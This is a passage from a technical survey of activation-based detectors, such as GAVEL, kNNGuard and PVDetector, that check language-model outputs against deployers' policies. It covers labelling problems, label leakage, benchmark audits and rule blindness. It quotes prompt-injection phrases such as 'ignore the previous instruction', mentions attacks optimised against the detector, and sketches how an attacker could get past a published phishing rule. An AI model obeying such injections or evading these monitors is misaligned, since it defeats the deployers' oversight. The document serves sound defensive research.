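Rozenfeld and colleagues found that when the monitored model simply reads these texts, its hidden states often match the concept only weakly. They therefore paired each text with the instruction "Think about making threats while revising the following" and recorded the hidden states of the tokens the model generated. Classifiers trained on these states were more accurate than classifiers trained on states from reading alone. They were also more accurate than classifiers trained on states from revisions made without naming the concept, so at least part of the gain came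 from naming it.

Every recorded token gets a "yes" for its dataset's concept and a "no" for the other 22. These "no" labels are often wrong. "Pay your tax bill in gift cards or face arrest" is a threat, but it also concerns taxation and payment tools, and in the dataset for threats it would count as an example of neither. Covering the combinations would take far more data, since 23 concepts form 253 pairs. Still, 54% of the malicious dialogues the detector caught had at least one token with several concepts above their thresholds, though this figure doesn't measure how many of the overlaps were real.

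The instruction to think about threats could cause errors. The monitored model doesn't receive this instruction in use, so its states may differ from those in training. GPT-4.1 also wrote the dialogues on which Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the detector, so any patterns in its style would appear in both the training and test sets.

### Judges and human reviewers

If the text already exists, a person or a model has to read it and label it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to find invented names, dates and citations in other models' answers. Claude marked each name, date or citation, searched for evidence, and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two as invented.

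A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The judge found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the items that were still correct.

At those rates, most "invented" labels can be wrong when few items are invented. If 100 of 1,000 items were invented, the judge would flag 81 of them and 142 of the 900 genuine ones, so 64% of its "invented" labels would be wrong. A probe trained on enough examples can average out random mistakes, but not consistent ones, such as a tendency to label obscure people as invented because the search found nothing. If the same judge also labels the test set, repeating these consistent mistakes will raise the probe's score.

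The wording of the judge's question also matters. Sadhu and colleagues asked an eight-billion-parameter judge whether each text was harmful or unsafe. Its AUROC was 0.864 on a set of jailbreak prompts. On AIReg-Bench, where human experts had judged whether technical documents met regulations, it was 0.179, far worse than guessing. A document can break a regulation without being harmful in the sense the judge was asked about.

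A trained classifier can also supply the labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the yes-or-no labels in its synthetic data with probabilities from a fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4. The probes did about as well with either kind of label.

### Labels from what an agent did

For agents, a developer can check actions instead of judging text. Test environments such as AgentDojo give an agent simulated tools and data, plant an attacker's instruction in the data, and use code to check whether the agent carried it out. The meal-kit company could run its assistant on refund requests and then check whether it refunded any account under fraud review.

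A check on outcomes can miss an attempted violation. An agent that tries to obey an attacker but mistypes the account number gets the label "no violation", although its hidden states may look just like those of an agent that succeeded. The same request can also succeed on one run and fail on the next, so each run needs its own label.

A label is also specific to a particular model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested their probes partly on 2,500 prompts by red-teamers, people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers kept a prompt only if a classifier judged that it had drawn a harmful answer. But the red-teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models, and the probes read the hidden states of a Claude 3 model, which might have refused some of the same prompts.

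### One label, many tokens

Most of these methods give one label to a whole text. A detector that can stop an answer midway needs a score at every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same question about roast chicken, and then one of them turns to legal advice. Every token in that conversation has the label 1, and every token in the other has the label 0, although the openings are identical. At each opening token the probe must give the same probability $p$ in both, so its average loss is

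$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p = 0.5$. Ordinary training therefore pushes the probe to treat a question about chicken as half suspicious.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who raise this problem, made two changes to the training. They averaged the token scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, and they weighted the loss at each position the way softmax pooling weights its score:

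$$L = \sum_t w_t\, \text{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big) $$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, $w_t$ is its softmax weight, $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability, $y$ is the label of the whole conversation, and BCE is the logistic-regression loss for one example, without the penalty on large weights. At the temperature they used, 1, a position with a score of 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −4. The probe can now give the chicken question a low score with almost no increase in the loss, as long as it gives a high score once the legal advice begins. In a harmless conversation, false alarms get the most weight. Each change reduced the share of attacks that got past the probe, and using both reduced it most.

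The labels still don't identify which tokens violate the policy, so the high scores could fall on text that only tends to accompany a violation, such as a disclaimer that the assistant is not a lawyer.

Labelling individual tokens only partly solves this. In the phrase "born in 2002", the only wrong token may be the one for the last two digits, yet Obeso and colleagues had to label the whole phrase. They began by training on every token and gradually shifted to the highest-scoring token in each phrase. Sharma and colleagues had done much the same for whole answers. The shift is gradual because a classifier trained on the highest-scoring token learns from only one token at a time, which can make training unstable.

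The mismatch gets worse as texts get longer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested one probe that averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt, which dilutes the effect of a short dangerous passage. It did worse than the smallest language model in the comparison. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long texts, a possible remedy, raised their training costs more than tenfold.

### Text that another model wrote

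With synthetic data, the monitored model often reads text it would never have written. Its hidden states while reading someone else's violation may differ from its hidden states while committing one.

Labels for invented facts seem to carry over between models. Obeso and colleagues found that labelled answers from one model could train effective probes on another, and that probes trained on one model could also detect invented facts in other models' answers. This result may not extend to deception. A made-up citation is false whoever writes it, but deception depends on what the writer believes, so the same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another.

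A change of subject or task can reduce a probe's performance more. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The probes partly separated correct from incorrect answers when the training and test data came from the same source. They did so less well when that source was left out of the training data, and largely failed when trained on a different task. Probes trained and tested on each source separately did well, so the hidden states still contained the information, but its relation to correctness differed between sources. This favours labelling some examples from the product itself, even if a large public dataset on a similar topic is available.

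### How labels leak into the wording

Someone who writes a text to fit a label may reveal the label through word choice. OmniCompliance, the source of the regulatory cases, divides each case into a rule, a scenario and an outcome, for example "fined EUR 725,000 for privacy violations". Because the outcome reveals the label, Sadhu and colleagues deleted it and refitted their probe. The average AUROC fell only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the scenarios still revealed the label.

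One baseline was a direction in the hidden states that separates good film reviews from bad ones. It scored 0.914 on the same cases with no training on compliance, probably just because the descriptions of violations sound more negative. The researchers had decided before the experiment that the probe should clearly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 domains, but it did so in 11.

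They then ran bag-of-words classifiers on this and six other public benchmarks for compliance. They call a benchmark degenerate if the bag-of-words classifier scores high on it and the probe doesn't clearly do better.

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Bag of words (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | enforcement records | 0.896 | 0.952 | degenerate |
| DynaBench | verdicts told in the text | 0.982 | 0.784 | degenerate |
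| SafePyramid | predictable from the rule alone | over 0.90 | 0.871 | degenerate |
| AIReg-Bench | human experts | 0.957 | 0.943 | degenerate |
| CompliBench | verdicts told in the text, and metadata | 0.879 | 0.700 | borderline |
| FlexBench | moderation labels | 0.802 | 0.832 | clean |
| IFEval | checks by code | 0.574 | 0.628 | clean |

A detector can score high on the four degenerate benchmarks without comparing the case with the rule. On three of them, a bag-of-words classifier scored high without the rule in its input. On the fourth, SafePyramid, word counts from the rule alone scored above 0.90, while those from the conversation alone scored exactly 0.5.

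Expert labelling did not prevent leakage in AIReg-Bench, where the style of the documents revealed the labels. CompliBench leaked its labels through metadata. Of its 830 violating turns, 823 carried a modified instruction that had induced the violation, and a classifier that read this field scored 0.990.

The bag of words reached 0.982 on DynaBench when the researchers trained and tested it on different parts of the test set, but it did little better than chance when they trained it on the benchmark's training set. A detector trained in the intended way would therefore not have learned this shortcut. The test set still gives odd results. Latent Policy Guard, a policy-conditioned guard, scored 0.681 on it with the correct policy, 0.687 with an unrelated policy and 0.913 with no policy. One reason is that the guard reads only 1,024 tokens, so adding the policy cut off part of the conversation.

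IFEval uses code to check whether an answer follows instructions about its form. Words help very little in predicting these labels. The probe also does poorly, and simple counts of formal features matched or beat it in all seven categories. Following a formatting instruction is rather different from obeying a company's policy, so this is limited evidence about compliance. But IFEval is one of only two benchmarks in the audit on which a good probe score would have meant much.

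The same leak can affect any data that someone writes to fit a label, including constitutional data, contrastive pairs and texts for a single concept. A detector that learns the wording may still be useful, since most people who want legal advice probably use legal words, but it will miss people who ask in other words.

### What a usable dataset needs

A dataset can test whether a detector uses the rule only if it includes the same case under different rules. Sadhu and colleagues built one in which every rule and every scenario appears equally often with each label. They computed the labels from numerical limits and confirmed that a bag-of-words classifier scored exactly 0.500. They also read 45 of the 200 groups of cases and found flaws in four, all cosmetic.

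Training data needs hard negatives, which are harmless texts that closely resemble violations. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests can look like ordinary security work, so the researchers put hard negatives in both the training and test data. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. They set the thresholds on a different kind of data from the test data, and used some kinds of input, such as long prompts and existing jailbreaks, only in the test.

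Keeping training and test prompts separate may not be enough if many of them share a source. In OmniCompliance, 68% of the test cases shared a rule with a training case. Removing those test cases hardly changed the probe's overall AUROC (0.962 against 0.956), but in one domain, where only 31 cases were left, it fell from 0.909 to 0.731.

The meal-kit company would therefore want recipe questions that mention landlords and courts, and legal questions without legal vocabulary. It would also want some real customer messages, each labelled by two people to measure how often they disagree. To test whether the detector's output depends on the policy, it would need the same messages under a policy that allows legal advice, with the labels changed to match.

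## How does a deployer write a policy that a detector can enforce?

Deployers write policies in sentences, but a probe takes only numbers, so someone has to connect each rule to the probe's score. The four common ways to do this differ mostly in how much work it takes to change a policy.

| Where the rule goes | What the deployer does when the rule changes |
|---|---|
| Into the labels of the training data | Relabels or rewrites the affected examples and refits the probe |
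| Into a stored set of examples | Adds, removes or relabels examples |
| Into the system prompt | Edits the prompt, and probably collects new contrastive pairs |
| Into a logical formula over separately detected concepts | Edits the formula, and trains a detector only if a concept is missing |

All four changes can shift the scores, so the deployer should recheck the threshold each time.

### What a rule has to specify

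"Give no legal advice" is too vague for any of these methods. It leaves open whether the meal-kit assistant may explain what a use-by date means in law. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), which deals with rules on AI use in academic publishing, lists what a machine-readable policy should contain. Adapted to the meal-kit company, and leaving out its item on disclosure, the list might look like this:

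- **Scope:** the assistant's replies to customers.
- **Prohibited:** telling customers what their legal rights are or what legal steps to take.
- **Permitted:** explaining the labels on the company's own products, and stating its refund terms.
- **Evidence kept:** the flagged reply, its score and the version of the policy.
- **Tolerated error:** one false alarm per thousand harmless replies.
- **Consequence:** a scripted reply at first, and human review if it happens repeatedly.

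Companies are most likely to leave the tolerated error out of their policy. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* argues for setting it before seeing any cases, because afterwards a company can easily pick whatever number gives the verdicts it prefers. Setting it in advance is worthwhile even if the detector turns out to be bad.

A rule's scope matters more for agents. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which builds training data for policy guards, points out that an agent may propose a different action from the one the user requested, and that an action can succeed and still break the policy. A rule about refunds should therefore cover the refund itself as well as the customer's message.

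A probe is the wrong tool for rules that depend on facts the assistant may never see, such as the ban on refunds to accounts under fraud review. For these rules, Wu and Gong built a checker that simulates each proposed action on a graph of the organisation's data and tests whether the result would break a rule. A deployer can avoid a lot of wasted training by identifying these rules first.

### Rules built into the labels

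The most direct method is to label examples according to the rule and train a probe on them. *AASE* (2026), a preprint from Google, does this with a component called Activation Policy Compliance, which trains on matched pairs to separate the violation from the topic and style of the text. It reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00, but on only three company policies. The bag-of-words results on public benchmarks also showed that label leakage in the data can produce scores almost as high.

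If the meal-kit company decides to allow questions about food-labelling law, some of its training examples will have the wrong label. The company will have to relabel them, write a few more, refit the probe, and choose the layer and threshold again. Writing and checking the texts takes much longer than refitting the probe, because a difference of means over ten pairs takes only twenty passes through the model.

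That is a lot of work for a large organisation. Papernotes describes companies with dozens of policies, each with up to hundreds of rules. At ten pairs of texts per rule, thirty policies of a hundred rules each would need 60,000 texts. In a talk listed in the conference programme of OWASP, a software security non-profit, Oren Rachmil similarly complains that fine-tuned classifiers need constant retraining as policies change.

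The company also has to decide how many rules one probe should cover. With a separate probe for each rule, changing a rule affects only that rule's probe, and an alarm shows which rule it concerns. A single probe for the whole policy is simpler to run, but the company has to refit the probe whenever any rule changes, and its score doesn't show which rule the customer broke.

### Rules as a set of examples

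kNNGuard avoids refitting by keeping the examples themselves. Its developers, Abdelfattah and colleagues at the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, recommend a bank of 50 allowed and 50 prohibited prompts. The system stores the hidden states of each one. For a new prompt, it finds the $k$ nearest examples in the bank and lets them vote, with closer examples counting more:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i y_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

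Here $d_i$ is the distance to example $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the example is prohibited and 0 if it is allowed.

Suppose a customer asks, "Is my butcher's verbal promise binding?" and $k$ is 3. The nearest examples are a prohibited question about a lease at distance 0.2, an allowed question about boning a shoulder of lamb at 0.25, and a prohibited question about a deposit at 0.4. Their weights are 5, 4 and 2.5, so the score is 7.5/11.5 = 0.65. If the company then decides to allow questions about agreements with food suppliers, it can change the policy without any training by adding an allowed example to the bank. An example at distance 0.1 gets a weight of 10 and replaces the deposit question among the nearest three, so the score falls to 5/19 = 0.26.

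The real system uses 13 neighbours and repeats the vote at nine layers, giving more weight to layers where the two classes in the bank lie further apart. It also runs the vote on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model produces to summarise a text. If either the combined layer vote or the embedding vote is clearly more decisive than the other, the system uses that one. Otherwise it blends them.

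Abdelfattah and colleagues built the 100-prompt bank in 7.95 seconds. A bank of 13,854 prompts took about seven minutes, while fine-tuning the same base model took about seven hours. These times don't include the time spent deciding on the labels.

The system works best for restrictions on topic. Its F1 scores were 99.1% on coding instructions, 99.3% on code outputs and 95.3% on medical prompts, with false-positive rates of at most 0.9%. The average over all six domains was 87.4%, so the other three averaged about 77%: general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker inserts into the model's input). Prohibited prompts in those domains often resemble legitimate ones, so a prompt's nearest neighbours are a less reliable indication of whether it is prohibited.

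A bank can also encode conditions that nobody intended, such as prompt length. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) used two models with about four billion parameters, gave the system a bank of short prompts and tested it on longer ones. The AUROC of the hidden-state vote on harmful content fell from 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 for prompts of over 1,000. On a test for answers that a source document didn't support, it fell from 0.994 to 0.556.

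One cause was that hidden states shift as texts get longer. In one of the models, the average state of short supported answers had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the bank's average for that class (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.26 for long texts. So a bank of short questions defines a policy only for short questions. Adding a second bank of longer examples raised the AUROC on long harmful prompts to 0.722, and also scoring the text at regular intervals raised it to 0.828. The same kind of bank reached only 0.607 on long unsupported answers, where the evidence may be a single wrong sentence.

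#### Examples of compliance only

The whitening method, which Rachmil and colleagues published in December 2025, fits a mean and covariance to the compliant examples and flags outliers. It groups rules into categories to keep the number of examples manageable, and fits a separate mean and covariance for each category. It assigns a new response to the category with the most similar hidden states.

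In Papernotes' summary of the revised paper, about 100 examples per category gave an F1 of 75.6% on DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations under business policies, and 750 gave 79.1%. The best layer differed by category, with earlier layers working better for rules against leaking information and middle and later layers for rules about transactions. When a rule changes, the deployer has to refit that rule's category and recheck its layer and threshold, but can leave the other categories alone.

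The DynaBench results depend heavily on the model. F1 was 86.0% with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and between 66.8% and 78.4% with four others, compared with 73.1% for the largest DynaGuard model. The summary reports the best result inconsistently. It lists 82.2% for the same Qwen model in a comparison with other outlier detectors, and puts the lead over fine-tuned guards at 9.1 points in one place and 12.9 in another. DynaBench is also a weak test of whether a detector uses the policy. On Sadhu and colleagues' dataset, where every scenario appears under opposite rules, whitening had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing.

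To relax a rule with this method, the deployer only has to add examples of what is now allowed. Adding a prohibition can be harder. If the meal-kit company bans wine recommendations, it has to find and remove every compliant example that contains one. Even then, the detector may not flag a wine recommendation, because it flags only replies that look unusual next to the remaining replies about food.

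### Rules in the system prompt

Most deployers already put their policy in the system prompt. This helps, but *AgentPolicyForge* reports that agents given the policy still make substantial errors. Wang and colleagues built PVDetector to catch prompt injection, such as a user telling Recipe Master that its mission is complete and its restrictions no longer apply. PVDetector uses the fact that the policy affects the model's hidden states even when the model fails to follow it.

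To build the detector, the researchers gave the assistant 30 contrastive pairs of requests. In each pair, one request was about recipes and the other was about something else, such as recycling. None contained an attack. All the requests used the same system prompt, so the policy was present in every text and only the request varied. At each layer, the detector computes the difference between the two groups' mean last-token states and scores a new request by projecting its state onto that direction.

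The detector combines scores only from the layers where the violating and compliant requests differ in average score by at least as much as they do at the final layer. The researchers used 100 harmless requests to set the threshold, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

They then tested it on five kinds of attack. Some used simple phrases such as "ignore the previous instruction", and others used strings of characters optimised against the model. The table gives the range of miss rates across the attacks. The last four rows show the results when they used the direction from one assistant on another.

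| Assistant | Model | False-positive rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe Master | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.85% | 0% |
| Recipe Master | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.68% | 0–0.33% |
| Recipe Master | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.34% | 0% |
| Career adviser that must not reveal its prompt | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.34% | 0% |
| Factory monitor that may only read data | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.67% | 0% |
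| Trip planner, direction from Recipe Master | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.04% | 0–24.67% |
| Recipe Master, direction from trip planner | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.85% | 0–26.67% |
| Trip planner, direction from Recipe Master | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.26% | 0–0.33% |
| Recipe Master, direction from trip planner | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.79% | 1–6% |

Wang and colleagues also tried an attack meant to lower the detector's score while still getting the assistant to comply. The detector missed none in tests on 50 requests.

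The way the researchers selected the requests probably contributed to the impressively low miss rates. For the Recipe Master tests, they kept only off-topic requests that the assistant refused when asked plainly, and only harmless requests that it accepted. The detector was therefore never tested on requests that the model misjudged even without an attack. If the meal-kit assistant mistakes the question about the neighbour's plums for a cooking question, a detector that relies on the same model's hidden states may well make the same mistake. The off-topic requests also came from general instructions and exam questions, most of which have little to do with recipes.

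It isn't clear what the direction measures. When the researchers projected it onto the model's vocabulary, the closest words included "outside", "irrelevant" and "conflict", but also "sorry", "unable" and "cannot", so it may partly measure how likely the model is to refuse. The transfer results at least show that it doesn't just measure distance from recipes, because then trip-planning questions would score as high as other off-topic requests and the detector couldn't have separated them.

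In principle, a deployer could change the policy by editing the system prompt and keep the same direction, because the new prompt changes the hidden states. Swapping directions between assistants is a rough test of this. The swapped directions worked well on the Qwen model, but on the Llama model the detector missed about a quarter of one type of attack. Writing 30 new pairs takes little work, so deployers should probably do it after a significant change.

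### Rules as logical formulas

GAVEL separates the rule from the detector. One small network detects all 23 concepts that Rozenfeld and colleagues defined. Some concepts are topics, such as taxation. Others are things the model does, such as making a threat, or things it tells the user to do, such as clicking a link. A rule combines concepts using AND, OR and NOT, and specifies an action.

Their rule for phishing, where a fraudulent message tricks people into giving up information, is

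$$\text{create content} \wedge (\text{click} \vee \text{provide} \vee \text{personal information})$$

with "refuse" as the action. "Provide" means telling someone to hand over information, and "personal information" is a topic.

The network gives each token a probability for every concept, and a threshold turns each probability into a yes or no. GAVEL then builds a presence vector for the last $N$ tokens, with a 1 for every concept that appeared in those tokens and a 0 for the rest. It checks the rule against this vector after each new token.

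Suppose a user asks an assistant for an email that appears to come from a bank. As the assistant writes it, the presence vector changes as follows (the detections are invented).

| Text the assistant has just produced | Create content | Click | Provide | Personal information | Rule satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy to help with that. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Subject: Your account is on hold | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
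| We noticed a problem last night. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Open the link below within 24 hours. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The system could now stop the model before it finishes the email, replace the output with a scripted reply, or steer the hidden states, as conditional activation steering does when its condition is met. A reviewer can see which concepts triggered the alarm and at which tokens.

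Rozenfeld and colleagues usually set the window to the whole conversation, so a concept that appears once stays at 1 until the end. This catches scams that build up slowly, but it can also combine unrelated concepts. If a user asks for a birthday poem and later for help with a password, the conversation could satisfy the phishing rule, because the assistant has created content and then told someone to click. Using NOT to make an exception for a harmless concept is riskier still, because one mention of that concept can switch the rule off for the rest of the conversation.

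A yes or no for each concept gives the deployer little control over sensitivity. For rules that require several concepts at once, Rozenfeld and colleagues therefore also define a continuous score, the geometric mean of the concepts' probabilities:

$$S_R = \Big(\prod_{c \in C_R} P(c)\Big)^{1/|C_R|}$$

If a rule requires two concepts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, their geometric mean gives a score of 0.85. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, the score is 0.21. An ordinary average of the second pair would be 0.48, so the geometric mean is better at keeping the score low when one required concept is missing.

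#### What the tests found

The researchers tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content, election propaganda and romance scams. For each one, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 violating dialogues and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects, and GPT-5 checked them. The researchers used 50 of the violating dialogues in each set to choose thresholds. With a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for a classifier trained on whole dialogues from each category. Its average false-positive rate was close to zero, compared with 7% for the classifier.

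Most of that difference came from phishing and elections, where the classifier's AUROC was 0.89 and 0.90, while GAVEL scored 0.99 on both. On romance and e-commerce scams, the classifier scored 1.00, slightly above GAVEL. Logical rules may help most when violating and harmless dialogues share a subject, but this is a guess based on two categories.

GPT-4 matched GAVEL on plain dialogues when it was given a description of each violation. GPT-4 did much worse when the researchers mixed harmless chat into the violating dialogues, catching 12% of those that encouraged delusions and 15% of those with election propaganda. GAVEL still caught over 85% in every category. Its rules also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, although the training texts were in English.

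The false-alarm rate was much higher on conversations that the researchers hadn't written for the test. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of conversations in UltraChat, a collection of general conversations with an assistant, and 0.8% in DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. At the UltraChat rate, a deployer whose assistant has 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get 880 false alarms daily.

The wording of the rules may explain this. The phishing rule doesn't measure deception, so it matches an email drafted by the meal-kit company's assistant that says "Click here to choose next week's recipes". The election rule requires only content creation and electoral politics, so it matches a school essay about voting systems. The e-commerce rule requires personal information, a payment method and an instruction such as "buy" or "send", all of which appear in an ordinary checkout, so a shop could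 use the rule only with an exception.

Since language models wrote both the concept texts and the test dialogues, the result on UltraChat is probably a better guide to real use than the near-zero rates. The experiments tested only detection, so they don't show whether refusing, substituting a reply or steering would work well once a rule fires, or how much harm a wrong intervention would do.

### How finely to divide concepts

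Rozenfeld and colleagues advise starting from one specific violation, such as automating a financial scam over the phone, rather than a broad category such as "all phone scams". The deployer then picks a few concepts that describe what happens in that violation and combines them into rules. Concepts that are too narrow make the rules long and hard to maintain, while concepts that are too broad bring back false alarms.

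For the ban on legal advice, concepts such as "mentions a landlord" and "mentions a court" would be too narrow, because the company would need dozens of them. A single "legal advice" concept would work like an ordinary probe and have to be retrained whenever the definition changed. A reasonable choice is "law" AND "recommends a course of action". The company could reuse the second concept in a rule about medical advice, and the legal-advice rule would still let the assistant say that a recipe is named after a famous judge.

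Each extra concept also affects a rule's error rates. Suppose the detector recognises each concept in 95% of the conversations where it occurs, and its errors are independent. A rule that requires three concepts will then catch only 86% of violations, since 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. Accepting any one of several concepts makes a match more likely, including in harmless conversations. GAVEL's rule for romance scams accepts any of eight concepts, covering instructions and payment methods, as one of its conditions. If the detector wrongly found each of them in 1% of harmless conversations, it would find at least one in about 8%, still assuming independent errors. The rule's other conditions have to filter these out.

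A deployer could also look for concepts the model already represents, instead of writing texts for new ones. *ConceptGuard* (2025) builds logical rules from the features of a sparse autoencoder. This avoids collecting labelled texts for each concept, but someone has to sort the features, since some rarely activate and others respond only to boilerplate. Rozenfeld and colleagues object that an autoencoder may not learn the concept a policy needs. For example, it may have no feature for "recommends a course of action".

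Some conditions don't suit concept detectors. A detector for "mentions a time limit" can't tell whether a company kept data for longer than ninety days. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) handles such conditions in text. It turns a company's guidance on confidentiality agreements into logical rules and narrow questions. A language model answers the questions from the document, and ordinary code applies the rules to the answers. This takes more compute than a probe, but the answers can be numbers and dates.

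Changing a GAVEL rule is as easy as its developers claim if the concepts it needs already exist. The deployer edits the formula and checks the results on some test conversations. If the rule needs a new concept, someone has to write or generate a few hundred texts, record the language model's hidden states on them, and retrain the single network that detects all the concepts. Rozenfeld and colleagues released a tool that uses language models to propose the rules, concepts and texts. On samples from two existing benchmarks, the resulting detectors caught 97% of politically risky content and about 95% of hate speech.

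### Who writes and audits shared rules

GAVEL proposes that organisations share rules, as computer-security teams do for Snort and YARA, which detect attacks and malware using published patterns. Rules and concept texts are plain text, so a deployer can download them and train a detector for its own model. A regulator could publish a standard set, and a small company could adopt it without employing anyone who understands hidden states.

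Two companies could adopt the same GAVEL rule and still flag different conversations. A YARA rule that looks for a certain string of bytes finds the same string on every computer, but a GAVEL concept such as "make a threat" depends on what a network learned from a few hundred texts on one particular model, and on thresholds that the deployer chose. An auditor would therefore need the rule's formula, the concept texts, the thresholds and the results on a common set of test conversations.

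A deployer also needs to check the formula itself. Rozenfeld and colleagues print the phishing rule in a readable version and a logical version that should be equivalent. But where the readable version lists "grant", meaning an instruction to give someone access to an account or device, the logical version lists "provide", which is a separate concept in their vocabulary. An email that told its reader to approve a remote login, with no link and no mention of personal information, would satisfy the readable version but could get past the logical one. A lawyer who approved the readable version would have approved a different rule from the one the system enforces.

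So the person who owns the policy should approve example conversations as well as the rule's wording. For the ban on legal advice, the meal-kit company's lawyer could mark twenty or thirty borderline replies as allowed or prohibited. An engineer would write the formula and test it on those replies after every change. The same set would work for testing a probe, a bank of examples or a system prompt, as long as nobody uses it for training.

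Publishing rules also helps attackers, who can see which concepts to avoid. Rozenfeld and colleagues expect avoiding them to be difficult, since a tax scam is weaker without a threat, but they leave such attacks to future work. Avoidance may sometimes be easy. Under the phishing rule, for example, an attacker could ask for an email that contains no link and no request for information, then add both by hand.

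## Does the detector apply the rule, or only recognise suspicious material?

In the earlier example, a company keeps a customer's data for four hundred days, which breaks a ninety-day limit but not a two-year one. A detector that gives the same verdict under both rules isn't applying either of them.

Sadhu and colleagues describe a deployed guard that correctly flagged a company under a ninety-day rule, but also flagged the same case when the rule was removed or replaced with an unrelated one. They call this rule blindness and found it in every fast detector they tested. It is a serious problem for anyone who uses a detector as a legal control, because an alarm from a rule-blind detector means only that the case sounds like a violation.

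### Deleting the rule

Their own probe, the Internal Compliance Score, is the difference-of-means probe described earlier, with the sign reversed so that a high score means compliance. They tested whether the probe used the rule by refitting it from scratch on texts with the rule deleted or changed. The table compares its AUROC with that of a bag-of-words classifier.

| Text given to the detector | Probe | Bag of words |
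|---|---|---|
| The case and the correct rule | 0.952 | 0.896 |
| The case alone | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| The case and another rule from the same domain | 0.955 | – |
| The case and a rule from a different domain | 0.955 | – |
| The rule alone | 0.563 | 0.588 |

Deleting the rule did not reduce the detector's performance in any of the twenty regulatory domains. Results were similar in four larger models. The two Llama models showed no significant drops, and the two Qwen models showed drops in two domains each, with an average loss below 0.004.

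This doesn't prove that the probe can't use a rule. The labels in these cases can largely be predicted from the wording, so a detector could ignore the rule without becoming less accurate.

Sadhu and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each of twenty domains and one shared direction for all of them. The shared direction scored 0.953, compared with 0.952 for the separate ones. Rules on health records and rules on crypto-assets have little in common except that breaking them sounds bad, so the probe probably measures something close to how bad the material sounds.

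### Two rules crossed with two scenarios

A better test keeps the case fixed and changes the rule. Sadhu and colleagues first built 208 pairs, each presenting the same case under a permissive rule and a prohibitive one. The original probe scored 0.502, no better than guessing. Probes refitted on these pairs scored up to 0.94, but they could have done so by recognising permissive wording and ignoring the facts of the case, because the permissive rule always made the case compliant.

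They then built a test that rules out this shortcut by pairing each of two rules with each of two scenarios. In one example, a bank may run simplified checks on dormant accounts with balances below a limit. The first rule sets a different limit for each of two account types, and the second rule swaps those limits. Each scenario involves a different type of account, and both accounts hold $2,500.

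| | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: limit of $1,000 for retail, $5,000 for institutional | violation | compliant |
| Rule B: limit of $5,000 for retail, $1,000 for institutional | compliant | violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each verdict, so knowing only one of the two texts gives a fifty-fifty chance of guessing the verdict. The full test has 200 such groups of four, or 800 cases.

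Adding up separate clues from the two texts doesn't help either. Suppose a detector gives each rule a score $r$ and each scenario a score $c$, and flags a case when the sum is high enough. Then

$$(r_A + c_1) + (r_B + c_2) = (r_A + c_2) + (r_B + c_1)$$

where $c_1$ is the retail account and $c_2$ the institutional one. The left side is the total score of the two violations and the right side is the total for the two compliant cases. Since the totals are equal, both violations can't be above a threshold with both compliant cases below it. The AUROC within each group is exactly 0.5, whatever the scores are.

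A probe can avoid this problem if the monitored model has already combined the rule with the scenario, because the probe may then be able to read the result from the hidden states. The test measures whether this happens.

| Detector | AUROC | Groups with all four verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.500 | 0% |
| Internal Compliance Score, on three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
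| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1% |
| Best probe refitted on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11% |
| Judge with eight billion parameters, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| The same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74% |

Tossing a coin for each case would get all four right in 6.25% of groups. Many detectors did worse because they ignored the rule. Such a detector gives each scenario the same verdict both times, so it gets exactly two of the four cases right.

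Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard could not succeed on this test, because they detect a fixed list of harms and never receive the rule. Among the other detectors, refitting helped only in larger models. Refitted probes stayed at 0.50 to 0.51 on the one-billion-parameter model. The best result, 0.670, came from a small MLP on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model.

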